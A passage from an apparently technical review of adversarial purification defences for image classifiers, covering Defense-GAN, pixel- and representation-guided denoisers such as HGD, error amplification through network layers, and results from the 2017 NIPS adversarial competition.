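The search has no access to the clean image, so it minimises the distance to the attacked one. Expanding the square shows what this does:

‖G(z) − (x + δ)‖² = ‖G(z) − x‖² − 2(G(z) − x)·δ + ‖δ‖²

The term ‖δ‖² is the same for every z, so it doesn't affect the search. The defender wants to minimise ‖G(z) − x‖², the squared distance to the clean image x. The middle term lowers the error of any generated image that differs from x in the direction of δ, so the attacker can use it to steer the search.

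In the toy world, raising ε from 0.10 to 0.15 is enough to make the purifier return a dog. The attacked cat becomes (0.35, 0.55, 0.45), and the errors of the two restarts swap, to 0.060 on the cat side and 0.027 on the dog side. The purifier now returns (0.283, 0.683, 0.383), a valid dog image with no noise left to detect, so the label is wrong for the original cat.

Larger perturbations do reduce Defense-GAN's accuracy in the experiments. With 400 steps, raising ε from 0.10 to 0.30 in the transferred FGSM attack lowered accuracy from 98.6% to 93.1% on MNIST and from 88.4% to 51.3% on Fashion-MNIST. Defense-GAN doesn't cause all of the drop on Fashion-MNIST, since Samangouei and colleagues note that at ε = 0.3 even people find the clothing hard to recognise.

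Running the search for more steps can lower accuracy on attacked images. In the MNIST table above, going from 400 steps to 1,600 raised clean accuracy but lowered accuracy on attacked images from 93.3% to 90.8%. Samangouei and colleagues attribute this drop to the search retaining some of the adversarial noise once it has run long enough to fit fine detail. The effect is less clear on Fashion-MNIST, where the drop from 55.2% at 800 steps to 53.4% at 1,600 is about the size of the reported variation between runs. The best number of steps therefore depends on the attack, and Samangouei and colleagues concede that L and R may be hard to tune without knowing the attack.

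A different measure of closeness might help. *Invert and Defend* calls squared pixel error a poor measure of the distance between images and uses distances between features when it checks for attacks. Cowboy, a related purifier, adds a discriminator's score to the quantity the search optimises.

The remaining error, ‖G(z*) − v‖², can also be used to detect attacks. If G can reproduce clean images but not attacked ones, a large error suggests an attack, so Samangouei and colleagues propose flagging images whose error exceeds a threshold. This worked well against FGSM when the search for z* used many steps and restarts. It worked badly when ε was very small, because attacked images then lie almost as close to the range of G as clean ones do.

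### Pictures the generator cannot draw

A purifier that replaces every image is limited by what its generator can produce. On CelebA, Ilyas and colleagues' gender classifier had 97% accuracy on clean photographs, but only 84% after the purifier replaced them with generated faces. With the purifier in place, an FGSM attack at ε = 0.05 (on a pixel scale from −1 to 1), computed on the classifier alone, lowered accuracy only from 84% to 82%, so most of the errors came from the purifier rather than the attack.

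Retraining the classifier on the generator's reconstructions recovers some of this loss. Samangouei and colleagues argue that in theory retraining should make no difference, since a good generator reproduces clean images almost exactly. On MNIST the difference was small. On Fashion-MNIST with 200 steps, a classifier trained on the original images had 83.7% accuracy on purified clean images, while one trained on reconstructions had 91.5%. The accuracies under attack in the earlier table all come from retrained classifiers, so adding Defense-GAN to an existing classifier without retraining would probably give somewhat lower accuracy on harder data.

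The problem grows with the variety of the images. In 2017 Ilyas and colleagues had no good generator for ImageNet, so they used an untrained network instead, following an earlier method called the deep image prior. The latent code stays fixed at a random value while the search adjusts the network's weights until its output resembles the incoming image. Convolutional networks tend to reproduce the overall picture before the noise, so stopping early removes some of the perturbation.

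The experiment used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and attacked only the classifier, with an iterated version of FGSM. At ε = 0.05, again on the −1 to 1 scale, replacing the images raised accuracy on attacked images from 2% to 40% but lowered it on clean images from 71% to 52%. At ε = 0.1, the search had to stop after 100 steps because longer runs also rebuilt the perturbation. With that limit, accuracy on clean images was only 35%. According to *NAPPure* (2025), most purifiers have since moved to diffusion models because these models generate better images.

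### Misclassified pictures inside the range

Even a perfect generator and a perfect search can leave adversarial noise in the image. The toy generator could draw only two narrow families of pictures. Suppose a more capable one could draw every picture that counted as plausible in the earlier example, meaning every picture whose third pixel is 0.10 brighter than its first. The attacked cat, (0.40, 0.50, 0.50), meets that condition, so the search would find it with an error of zero and return it unchanged.

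Ilyas and colleagues turn this possibility into an optimisation problem. Write C(·) for the classifier's list of class probabilities, and suppose that someone has successfully attacked the whole pipeline. The search returns G(z) for the clean image and G(z′) for the attacked one, and C gives them very different probabilities. If the purifier rejects every image further than τ from its generated replacement, both replacements lie within τ of the images they replace. The triangle inequality then gives

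‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ τ + ‖δ‖ + τ

So every successful attack implies a pair of generated pictures that are close together but get very different probabilities. With r for the largest distance allowed between them, the worst pair is the solution to

maximise ‖C(G(z)) − C(G(z′))‖² over z and z′, subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖² ≤ r²

Ilyas and colleagues call this an "overpowered" attack. It lets the attacker choose both pictures, whereas a real attacker must start from a given image and has limited control over where the search ends. If the classifier's probabilities differed only slightly for even the worst pair, no real attack within the distance limit could change its output by much.

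To handle the distance limit, they turn the problem into a game:

min over λ ≤ 0, max over z, z′: ‖C(G(z)) − C(G(z′))‖² + λ(‖G(z) − G(z′)‖² − r²)

If a pair is too far apart, the last bracket is positive, so minimising over λ makes the total very low by using a large negative value. If the pair is within the limit, the minimum is at λ = 0, which leaves only the gap in probabilities. The maximum over pairs is therefore reached within the limit.

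They ran the game by gradient descent for 10,000 steps on the CelebA classifier. The allowed difference within a pair corresponds to roughly two or three of the 255 brightness steps per value. Of the resulting pairs, 93% were within this limit, and the classifier gave the two images different labels in 57% of those. Many of the pairs with different labels showed faces of ambiguous gender, where a slight change to the eyes or facial hair moved the classifier from near certainty in one label to near certainty in the other. *Obfuscated Gradients* also found misclassified images among those a generator can produce on MNIST.

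None of the pairs in the 2017 experiment changed the final label when Ilyas and colleagues sent them through the full pipeline. The search is imperfect and found latent codes slightly different from the ones the attack had chosen. Ilyas and colleagues did not want the defence to depend on this accident. Their caution seems justified, because they report in a later version of the paper that the overpowered attack reduced accuracy to 0% even with the search in place.

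Their remedy is adversarial training on the generator's range. The classifier's weights minimise

μ × (largest gap between close pairs) + (1 − μ) × (ordinary classification loss)

where μ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. In each training round, 500 steps of the overpowered attack produce a batch of pairs, and the classifier pays a penalty for the gap between its outputs on each pair. Accuracy on clean photographs, without the search, stayed at 97%. When the researchers repeated the full attack on the retrained classifier, the share of close pairs with different labels fell from 57% to 22%. The average divergence between the two sets of probabilities fell much further, from 2.47 to 0.08.

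The remaining 22% is less alarming than it sounds, because a generator that can morph one face gradually into another will produce some faces near the boundary between two labels, and neighbouring pictures on either side of that boundary must get different labels. The retrained classifier gives such pictures similar, uncertain probabilities, which is reasonable if the faces are ambiguous. A more serious limitation is that gradient descent may miss the worst pair, so nobody has computed the bound that makes the argument attractive.

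In the later version of the paper, retraining also raised post-search accuracy on clean photographs from 84% to 90%, and accuracy under the overpowered attack was 90%. Against FGSM computed on the classifier alone, accuracy rose from 82% to 86% at ε = 0.05 but fell from 80% to 77% at ε = 0.1.

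## Why can an image with almost no noise left still be misclassified?

A purifier can remove nearly all of a perturbation, measured by pixel values, and still leave enough to change the classifier's label. An attack makes thousands of tiny changes that all push the classifier's score in the same direction, and the changes that remain after purification may still do so. Even when the score is a linear function of the pixels, these small changes can add up to a large effect.

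### When 5% of the perturbation remains

Many ImageNet classifiers take images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, so they have d = 150,528 inputs. Suppose a classifier computes the score w·x by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results, and that every weight has magnitude a, with some positive and some negative. As in the earlier linear examples, FGSM moves the score by ε times the sum of the weights' magnitudes, which is εad here. If a purifier then removes 95% of the perturbation evenly, every input is still off by 0.05ε.

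The squared error per input falls from ε² to 0.0025ε², or 0.25% of its original value. For an attack at ε = 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, each input is now off by 0.8 of a brightness step, which is too small to see. But the effect on the score falls only to 0.05εad, or 5% of its original value.

Random noise of the original size makes a useful comparison. If a coin flip decides whether each input goes up or down by the full ε, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by εa√d. The ratio between the two effects is

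0.05εad / (εa√d) = 0.05 × √150,528 ≈ 19

The invisible 5% of the perturbation that remains after purification moves the score about 19 times as far as random noise that is 20 times as strong in every pixel. The purifier would have to remove about 99.74% of the perturbation for the remainder to move the score no further than the noise typically does. The gap is smaller for smaller images. The same 5% residue has 2.8 times the effect of the noise for a CIFAR-10 picture and 1.4 times for an MNIST digit.

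Whether the remaining noise changes the label depends on how far the clean image was from the decision boundary. If the full attack moves the score by 100 points, 5% of that shift is 5 points, which is enough to mislabel an image that was 4 points from the boundary but not one that was 10 points away.

Liu, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Purification of Information Masking*, use a similar linear score to compare two imperfect purifiers. One shrinks the perturbation everywhere to a fraction s of its size, and the other erases it from all but a fraction s of the image. Both reduce the perturbation's expected effect on the score to s times the original, but shrinking reduces the squared error to s² of the original, while erasing reduces it only to s. With s = 0.05, that is 0.25% against 5%. Training a generator on squared error therefore strongly favors shrinking the perturbation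 everywhere over erasing it from 95% of the image, even though the linear classifier is equally wrong after both.

### What the linear case leaves out

The residue moves the score farthest relative to the noise, about 19 times as far, when all the weights are equal. If the weights followed a bell curve, it would move the score about 15 times as far, so assuming equal weights makes little difference.

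More importantly, the example treats the residue as an exact scaled-down copy of the attack. A real purifier also blurs edges and invents texture, and nothing in particular makes those errors point in the classifier's most sensitive direction. Real classifiers are also nonlinear, so the most harmful direction changes from image to image, and even along the path from the attacked image back to the clean one.

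For linear classifiers, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that random noise has to be roughly √d times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation to change the label, where d is the number of input dimensions. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) extend this result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary, the surface on which two classes tie, bends very little. They measure flatness by the size of the largest ball that can touch the boundary while staying on one side of it. Their estimates agreed closely with tests on deep networks, which suggests that real boundaries are fairly flat in this sense.

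Fawzi and colleagues also analyze noise that is only partly adversarial. If an attacker can use only m randomly chosen directions out of d, the smallest perturbation that changes the label is about √(d/m) times the unrestricted minimum. With 1% of the directions, it is ten times the minimum, compared with several hundred times for purely random noise on an ImageNet photograph. A purifier that blocked a random 99% of directions could therefore still let a small harmful perturbation through, although the attacker would have to design it for the remaining directions.

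### Less pixel error, lower accuracy

Liao and colleagues trained two pixel-guided denoisers on photographs. Pixel-guided means that the training loss is the pixel-by-pixel difference from the clean image, in this case the absolute difference. Neither denoiser is a GAN or has a discriminator. The target classifier was Inception v3, an ImageNet network.

The cruder of the two denoisers is an autoencoder, which compresses the image through smaller and smaller layers and rebuilds it from what remains, losing fine detail. The other is a denoising U-net, which has extra connections that carry detail from each shrinking stage directly to the growing stage of the same size. It also estimates the perturbation and subtracts it from the input instead of rebuilding the whole image.

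Liao and colleagues made 210,000 attacked training images from 30,000 photographs, using one-step and iterated FGSM with ε between 1 and 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. They tested on 10,000 other photographs. Some of the test attacks used gradients from Inception v3, alone or together with those of two other networks. Others used only gradients from Inception v4, which was not used in training. None of the attacks took the denoiser into account. Each cell below gives the pixel error, then the classifier's accuracy.

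| Test images | No purifier | Autoencoder | Denoising U-net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.0000, 76.7% | 0.0360, 58.3% | 0.0150, 75.3% |
| Attack using Inception v3, ε = 4 | 0.0177, 14.5% | 0.0359, 51.4% | 0.0140, 20.0% |
| Attack using Inception v3, ε = 16 | 0.0437, 14.4% | 0.0360, 36.7% | 0.0164, 13.8% |
| Attack using Inception v4, ε = 4 | 0.0176, 61.2% | 0.0360, 55.9% | 0.0140, 67.5% |
| Attack using Inception v4, ε = 16 | 0.0451, 41.0% | 0.0369, 48.8% | 0.0181, 55.7% |

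The original caption defines the error as the distance between the input image and the denoised image. This doesn't fit the undefended images, which were not denoised and would therefore have an error of zero. The numbers make sense as distances from the clean image, which is also what the training loss measures. The scale is unclear too, so the errors can only be safely compared within the table. If the error were the average change per value on the 0-to-1 scale, it could not exceed 4/255, or 0.0157, for undefended images at ε = 4, but the table has 0.0177.

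At ε = 16, the U-net cut the pixel error of the Inception v3 attacks by more than 60%, but accuracy was slightly lower than with no purifier. The autoencoder left more than twice as much pixel error as the U-net but raised accuracy to 36.7%.

After passing through the U-net, images attacked at ε = 4 were slightly closer to their originals (0.0140) than clean images were (0.0150), yet the classifier labelled only 20.0% of the attacked images correctly, against 75.3% of the clean ones. The size of the error therefore can't be what matters most. At ε = 16, attacks that used Inception v4 left slightly more pixel error after the U-net than Inception v3 attacks did, but accuracy was higher, at 55.7%, presumably because a perturbation aimed at another network lines up less well with Inception v3's sensitive directions.

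The autoencoder's error barely changes from row to row and is just as large on clean images, so nearly all of it must be lost detail. Some of the perturbation seems to disappear along with that detail. At ε = 4, the autoencoder's outputs were twice as far from the originals as the attacked images it received, yet accuracy rose from 14.5% to 51.4%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 18 points. *Adversarial Purification via Super Resolution and Diffusion* (2025) notes that purifiers built on diffusion models can also return images further from the original than the attacked ones were.

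### Following the error through the classifier

To find out what happened to the leftover perturbation, Liao and colleagues compared the classifier's activations, layer by layer, for a clean image x and a perturbed version x_p. Their measure is

E_l = ‖f_l(x_p) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

where f_l is the list of activations at layer l and ‖·‖ adds up absolute values. E_l is thus the size of the error relative to the signal at that layer.

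We can try the measure on the three-pixel classifier from earlier, whose only layer is its score. The clean cat was (0.50, 0.40, 0.60), and the plausible picture that was still misclassified was (0.43, 0.47, 0.53). The pixel differences add up to 0.21 and the clean pixel values to 1.50, so the relative error in the pixels is 14%. The scores differ by 0.42 and the clean score is 0.40, so the relative error in the score is 105%. The cat that was 0.30 brighter in every pixel has a relative error of 60% in the pixels and zero in the score.

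Liao and colleagues averaged E_l over 30 images attacked with four-step iterated FGSM at ε = 16. They computed the attack on Inception v3 and two other networks together, and added Gaussian (random) noise to the clean images for comparison. The U-net suppressed much of the perturbation in the pixels, but the remainder grew steadily relative to the signal as it passed through the layers. At the top layer it was far above the random noise and close to the level of an unpurified attacked image. They call this the error amplification effect.

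The error can grow in this way even if each layer amplifies it only slightly. If each of 20 layers increased the relative error by 20%, it would end up 38 times as large. Random noise is less likely to grow like this because it isn't aligned with the patterns that the layers respond to most strongly.

Liao and colleagues also plotted the perturbation that the U-net denoiser removed from each value against the perturbation that the attack had added, and fitted a straight line. Perfect purification would put every point on a line of slope 1. The fitted slope was below 1, so on average the U-net removed only part of the perturbation and left a weakened copy. The linear example assumed roughly this, although the real points scatter around the line.

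A denoiser that cannot predict the perturbation reliably will tend to remove too little of it. Suppose it predicts the direction of each FGSM change correctly 75% of the time and always subtracts the full ε. It removes the perturbation from three quarters of the values but doubles it in the other quarter, so on average half of it remains, and the fitted slope would be 0.5.

The layerwise curves, which cover 30 images, one attack and one classifier, show that a large relative error reaches the top layer. Liao and colleagues infer that this error causes the wrong labels. This inference is reasonable because the label depends directly on the top layers. They also found that denoisers trained to keep those layers close to their clean values restore much more accuracy, which supports the inference.

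In an independent test, Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019), in *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs*, trained two denoisers to minimize squared error and put them in front of five classifiers for TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. They computed the attacks on a different, smaller network. For the stronger of their two iterated FGSM attacks, the denoisers cut the squared error by 61–64% and raised accuracy from 32–41% to 48–71%. These were training images that the classifiers had labelled almost perfectly before the attack.

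Pixel error was again a poor predictor of accuracy. Yoon and colleagues found that, on denoised validation images, the squared error was 2.703 for one-step FGSM and 1.415 for iterated FGSM, but the classifier's accuracy was about the same, at 45.5% and 45.7%. For the weakest attack, whose perturbations were tiny before denoising, the denoiser increased the squared error.

In a test on 1,000 images, the Euclidean distance between clean and attacked activations stayed small in the convolutional layers and then jumped in the final fully connected layer, where each output depends on all the inputs. This sudden jump doesn't look much like steady amplification across the layers. The denoisers reduced the distance only a little in most of the networks.

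The two measures are hard to compare, though, because Yoon and colleagues divide the distance by the number of activations, while E_l divides it by the size of the activations. Yoon and colleagues' curve can therefore jump just because the last layer's activations are larger. They also report the cosine distance, which compares the directions of two activation vectors and ignores their magnitudes. In three of the five networks, the cosine distance grew gradually through the convolutional layers, roughly as expected from error amplification. In the other two it rose, fell and rose again, and in every network except one it shrank at the last layer. Amplification seems to be real, but how steady it looks depends on the classifier and the measure.

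In *Robust Adversarial Example Detection Algorithm Based on High-Level Feature Differences*, Mu, Li and colleagues (2025) look for attacks in the last convolutional layer. They give the amplification of adversarial noise through the layers as their reason, but do not measure it again.

### Where the residue comes from

An image purified by the U-net can still be misclassified partly because the network has a direct path from input to output. Like IP-GAN, the U-net subtracts its estimate of the perturbation from the attacked image, so any part it fails to estimate remains unchanged. Its internal connections between stages of equal size also carry fine detail, which can include the perturbation.

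Such shortcuts, usually called skip connections, are popular in image restoration because they preserve sharpness. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, left the input-to-output connection out of their purifier because it could reintroduce harmful noise. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2021) did the same in *Adversarial Purification through Representation Disentanglement*. Both groups present this as a design choice and do not report how their purifiers perform with the connection included.

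The closest thing to a test of whether skip connections let the perturbation through is the comparison between the autoencoder and the U-net, in which the autoencoder did better against the attacks that used Inception v3. But Liao and colleagues' U-net differs from their autoencoder in two ways. It has skip connections between stages, and it subtracts the noise instead of redrawing the image, so we can't tell which difference let the perturbation through. Skip connections also can't be the whole explanation, because the representation-guided denoisers from the same work have the same U-net structure and work much better. A network without skip connections can also copy a perturbation if its layers are wide enough to hold it, as APE-GAN's are for CIFAR-10 images.

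Purification can also leave noise behind because the perturbation resembles the image. Ordinary denoising relies on noise being random and unrelated to the picture, so a network can learn what pictures look like and discard the rest. Bai and colleagues point out that an attack computes its perturbation from the image, so the two are correlated. They argue that a denoiser trained to map attacked images to clean ones will overfit to the adversarial patterns. As evidence, they show the frequency spectra of a Gaussian noise sample and an adversarial perturbation. The perturbation has more high-frequency content (rapid changes between neighbouring pixels) mixed with the content of the image. These samples are only an illustration, and Bai and colleagues do not measure how strong the correlation is or how much residue it causes.

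The purifier RDP is designed to separate the clean image from the perturbation during training. One branch restores the clean image, and a second rebuilds the attacked image from the first branch's features and its own. If training works as intended, the first branch's features describe only the clean image, and the second branch's features capture the perturbation. After training, only the first branch purifies images. RDP is also trained to match the activations of a fixed network and to fool a discriminator, so the separation is just one part of the method.

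Bai and colleagues tested RDP on attacks at ε = 16 that they computed on an ensemble of networks and transferred to an adversarially trained classifier. With RDP, the error rate averaged 14.9% over five attacks, compared with 21.0% for the purifier of Naseer and colleagues and 26.2% for a denoiser of the kind Liao and colleagues designed. Removing the second branch made RDP worse, which somewhat supports separating the perturbation from the picture. In a harder test, the attacker had access to both RDP and the classifier and ran a targeted ten-step PGD attack at ε = 16. Accuracy was 71.3%, compared with 0.74% without a defence. However, Bai and colleagues had added random noise to the defence for this test, and ten steps is not many for an attack on a randomised defence.

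Liu and colleagues divide the image into square patches and argue that the perturbation left in a purified patch comes mainly from the same patch in the attacked image and from other patches with similar content. For example, a photograph of a brick wall contains many nearly identical patches. If the attack has altered them in similar ways, a network that rebuilds one brick from the others may also rebuild that brick's perturbation.

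Their purifier, IMPure, addresses the two routes separately. It shuffles the 16 × 16 patches into several groups and encodes each group on its own. It then rebuilds each group mainly from the others, with that group's own information masked, and assembles the results. Masking should keep the purifier from copying a patch's own perturbation. To handle similar patches, Liu and colleagues mix pieces of the attacked image back into the purified one during training, before a separate network compares its features with those of the clean image. This trains the generator to produce images that keep the right features even when some of the perturbation remains around them.

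Against nine oblivious attacks at ε = 16/255, IMPure raised Inception v3's accuracy from 0–26.4% to 58.5–84.3% on images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack. Accuracy on the clean images fell from 100% to 87.3%. On the attack that was hardest for IMPure, it scored 58.5%, while ComDefend, an earlier purifier that relies on pixel loss, scored 2.8%. These are good results, but they only measure accuracy, and Liu and colleagues do not trace any leftover noise back to the patch it came from.

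Their comparison of masking methods partly tests the leakage theory. Blanking out the patches worked worst against most attacks, even though it should be the best way to stop a patch from copying itself. It did comparatively well against three attacks designed to transfer between networks. Adding random noise to both the image and its features worked best overall. Blanking also destroys the patch's clean content, so this result doesn't refute the theory, but it suggests that stopping same-patch copying is only part of the problem. *AMRM-Pure*, which describes a newer purifier that also works with patches, reports that adversarial noise significantly distorts the relationships between patches.

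Purifiers seem to weaken or redirect perturbations more often than they undo them. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* mapped how purification changes the response to small perturbations and found that few regions returned to the original response.

### Why a discriminator may miss it

The denoisers in these layerwise experiments had no discriminator, and neither Liao and colleagues nor Yoon and colleagues applied their measures to a GAN purifier. Like those denoisers, APE-GAN trains with a pixel loss and feeds the attacked image through its generator, so it is likely to fail in a similar way. The experiments don't show whether its discriminator would prevent this.

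An ideal discriminator could prevent some of this misclassification. Any detectable trace of the perturbation would make the distribution of purified images differ from that of clean images, and the discriminator would detect the difference. But it receives each purified image without the original, so it cannot identify when a plausible image has shifted slightly towards the wrong class.

Real discriminators are more limited. The attacker chose the perturbation for its effect on the classifier, and the discriminator has different weights. Suppose a linear discriminator had weights of the same size as the linear classifier's above, but with unrelated signs. The leftover perturbation would act much like random noise on this discriminator, typically moving its score by 0.05εa√d. The same leftover perturbation would move the classifier's score √d (about 388) times as far.

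Training can narrow this gap, because the discriminator is trained to find whatever distinguishes purified images from clean ones. This would be easy if the classifier were linear, since FGSM would add the same pattern to every image, but with a real classifier the pattern varies from image to image. Blur and other generator artefacts are probably easier to detect, and a discriminator that can separate the images by blur alone gets little training signal to learn anything subtler. Still, networks can learn to recognise full-strength adversarial examples, as the MNIST detector mentioned earlier did when the attacker was unaware of it, so a discriminator may miss a weak residue but could also learn to detect it.

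The discriminator could even hinder removal of the perturbation. Naseer and colleagues use a pixel loss to encourage smoothness, which can weaken an adversarial pattern, and a discriminator to restore texture. Texture consists largely of rapid changes between neighbouring pixels, and Bai and colleagues found that much of the perturbation does too. It may be easier for a generator trained to keep images sharp to retain some of the attacked image's fine detail than to create new detail. None of these experiments measures whether the discriminator has this effect.

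For purifiers with discriminators, the most direct evidence comes from experiments that removed one loss at a time. Naseer and colleagues and Bai and colleagues each dropped the term that compares a fixed network's activations for the purified and clean images, but kept the pixel loss and the discriminator. Both defences became much weaker. For RDP, dropping the discriminator instead made only a slight difference. These results suggest that training a purifier for pixel similarity and realism is not enough. However, Naseer and colleagues also report that their purifier did not converge to a meaningful state without the activation term, so some of its weakness may have come from failed training rather than from adversarial noise that the discriminator failed to detect.

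## Does comparing the classifier's representations fix the problem?

Comparing the classifier's representations mostly fixes the problem when attackers don't know about the purifier. Liao and colleagues kept their denoising U-net and changed only its training loss. The new loss compares the activations that the purified and clean images produce deep inside the target classifier, rather than their pixels. On images attacked at ε = 16, the resulting high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) raised accuracy to around 70%, compared with 13.8% for the pixel-guided denoiser. But its outputs contained more pixel noise than the attacked images did, so HGD must be doing something besides removing pixel noise.

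Image generation already used losses of this kind. In *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, Johnson, Alahi and Fei-Fei (2016) trained networks to restyle photographs and to enlarge small ones, and compared each output with its target using the activations of a fixed classifier. They chose activations because pixel differences match human perception poorly: shifting a picture by one pixel produces a large pixel error, but people barely notice it. Their classifier was a stand-in for human vision, whereas HGD uses the network that the attacker wants to fool, so its loss measures the damage directly.

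### One training step

With f_l(x) again standing for the classifier's activations at layer l, the loss is

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖

where x̂ is the purified image. One step of training goes as follows:

1. The denoiser receives the attacked image x + δ, outputs an estimate r of the perturbation and subtracts it, so x̂ = x + δ − r.
2. The classifier processes x and x̂ separately, up to layer l.
3. The loss adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of activations.
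4. Backpropagation carries the gradient of the loss back through the classifier's layers to the pixels of x̂, and from there to the denoiser's weights.
5. The optimiser updates the denoiser's weights and leaves the classifier's alone.

With w for the denoiser's weights, the gradient is

∂L/∂w = −s · J · ∂r/∂w

Here s lists the sign of each difference in activations, and J is a matrix of how strongly each activation responds to each pixel of x̂. The gradient of the pixel loss has the same form without J, except that s lists the signs of the pixel differences. J therefore gives the most weight to the pixel changes that affect the classifier most. Computing J requires the classifier's weights, so HGD, like IP-GAN, loses some of the modularity that makes purifiers attractive.

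The three-pixel classifier has a single layer, which computes the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃, so J is (2, −3, 1). Suppose the denoiser currently outputs (0.43, 0.47, 0.53), the plausible picture that the classifier mislabels. Its score is −0.02 and the clean cat's is 0.40, so the loss is 0.42. The loss falls fastest if the pixels change in the proportions (+2, −3, +1). Changing them by 0.03 times those amounts gives (0.49, 0.38, 0.56), which scores exactly 0.40. (In real training the step changes the denoiser's weights, and the pixels change as a result.) An absolute-value loss on the pixels would instead push all three equally hard towards their clean values. The new picture still differs from the clean cat, (0.50, 0.40, 0.60), but its representation loss is zero, so training on that loss would not improve it further.

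### Features, logits or the label

Liao and colleagues tried three training losses for the denoiser. The feature-guided denoiser's loss compares x̂ with the clean image at the classifier's last convolutional layer, and the logit-guided denoiser's loss compares their class scores. The label-guided denoiser trains on the classifier's ordinary classification loss for x̂ instead of a comparison with the clean image, so it is the only one that needs a correct label for every training photograph.

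Deeper layers retain less information about the picture. Johnson and colleagues showed this by searching for images whose activations matched those of a given photograph. Matching an early layer produced an image almost indistinguishable from the photograph. Matching a late layer preserved the content and overall layout, but not the colour, texture or exact shape.

In Inception v3, the last convolutional layer outputs 2,048 maps of 8 × 8 numbers, and the classifier averages each map before computing the logits. The feature loss therefore penalises moving a feature to another part of the picture, while the logit loss does not if the averages stay the same. The logit loss still preserves the pattern of scores across all classes, not just the top one. For example, a photograph of a tabby probably gets higher scores for other cats than for trucks. The logit loss also preserves the classifier's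 mistakes, because its target is the scores the clean image received.

The label loss depends only on the probability of the correct class. In the three-pixel world, the implausible picture (1.00, 0.00, 1.00) has a lower label loss than the clean cat because its cat score is 3.00 and the clean cat's is 0.40. Its logit loss would be 2.60, the difference between the two scores.

### Accuracy against oblivious attacks

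HGD and the pixel-guided denoiser trained on the same 210,000 attacked images, which were made from 30 photographs of each ImageNet class. Liao and colleagues also tested an Inception v3 that other researchers had made more robust by ensemble adversarial training, in which the classifier trains on adversarial examples computed on several networks. That training took about 200 passes through attacked versions of 1.2 million photographs, while HGD needed fewer than 30 passes through its 210,000 images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

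| Defence | Clean | Attack using Inception v3, ε = 4 | Attack using Inception v3, ε = 16 | Attack using Inception v4, ε = 4 | Attack using Inception v4, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 61.2 | 41.0 |
| Pixel-guided denoiser | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 67.5 | 55.7 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9 | 69.8 | 58.0 | 72.4 | 62.0 |
| Feature-guided denoiser | 76.1 | 73.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 71.8 |
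| Logit-guided denoiser | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 72.2 |
| Label-guided denoiser | 74.9 | 75.8 | 73.2 | 74.5 | 71.1 |

The logit-guided denoiser lowers accuracy on clean images by half a percentage point and recovers most of the accuracy lost to the attacks. The last two columns show that it also works against attacks computed on a network not used in its training. It reduced the relative error E_l at the classifier's last layer to near the level of random noise, far below the pixel-guided denoiser's, which is consistent with these accuracy results.

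The label-guided denoiser is almost six points ahead of the feature-guided one in the ε = 16 column for Inception v3, although Liao and colleagues call the differences between the three versions insignificant. It is also the worst of the three on clean images, and at ε = 4 it does better on images attacked through Inception v3 than on clean ones. This may be because all its training images were attacked. The denoiser may also have learned from its training labels to use label information in the perturbation. Liao and colleagues mention that FGSM leaks this information into the image when the attacker computes the perturbation from the true label.

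The denoiser's accuracy varied somewhat between attacks. At ε = 16, the logit-guided denoiser kept 74.2% accuracy under one-step FGSM, but 64.1% under the four-step attack computed on Inception v3 and two other networks together. Liao and colleagues also ran a harder transfer test with attacks computed on five networks at once. Against the eight-step version at ε = 16, the logit-guided denoiser scored 59.4% and the adversarially trained classifier 59.3%. Against the one-step version, the denoiser scored 70.5% and the classifier 50.2%, so the denoiser seems to have a large advantage over adversarial training only when the attack is fairly weak.

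The comparison also leaves out attacks that use the defended classifier's own gradients, against which adversarial training should do best. In the supplement, the adversarially trained classifier kept 61.7% accuracy at ε = 16 under such attacks. HGD fell to 0% under the adaptive attack by Athalye and Carlini.

### New classes and a competition

A denoiser that trains on 30,000 photographs might memorise what certain objects look like. To test this, Liao and colleagues trained a logit-guided denoiser on 750 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with 40 photographs from each, and tested it on the other 250. Under attacks that used Inception v3 at ε = 16, accuracy on the unfamiliar classes was 65.7% with the denoiser and 15.3% without it. On clean images, it was 76.3% with the denoiser and 76.6% without it. The system did have some information about these classes, because the classifier had trained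 on all 1,000 and the logit loss compares the scores for all of them. But the denoiser had no pictures of those objects to memorise, so it must have learned something more general about the perturbations.

Liao and colleagues also entered a feature-guided version of HGD in a competition that Google Brain organised for the 2017 NIPS conference. Teams submitted programs that attacked or classified images, and the organisers ran the attacks against all the defences on 5,000 secret photographs, with ε between 4 and 16 (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*). A defence's score was the share of attacked images it labelled correctly, averaged over the attacks. HGD came first of 107 entries with a score of 0.9532, ahead of 0.9235 for the runner-up. It took about half a second per image, which was faster than the other leading entries.

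The score is higher than anything in the table above, probably because the photographs were easier. The organisers had labelled them with an existing classifier and kept those whose labels people confirmed, which would exclude most pictures that confuse classifiers even without an attack. The entry also had more protection than a single HGD. It averaged the logits of four classifiers, each with its own denoiser, and two of the classifiers were adversarially trained. The denoisers were trained on fourteen kinds of input, including clean images and images with random noise. The competition result is therefore weak evidence of how much the representation loss contributed to the win.

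Kurakin and colleagues later computed each defence's accuracy against the attack that lowered it most. For HGD, the winner, this was 11.84%. The best worst-case accuracy was 53.58%, from a team that had finished 24th with an average score of 0.8717. An attacker who could try several methods and keep the most effective one would therefore have reduced HGD's accuracy far more than its average suggests, even without knowing how it worked. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still credits HGD with better robustness to both white-box and black-box attacks and cites its first place. This claim is easy to overinterpret, because the white-box attacks in the original experiments ignored the denoiser.

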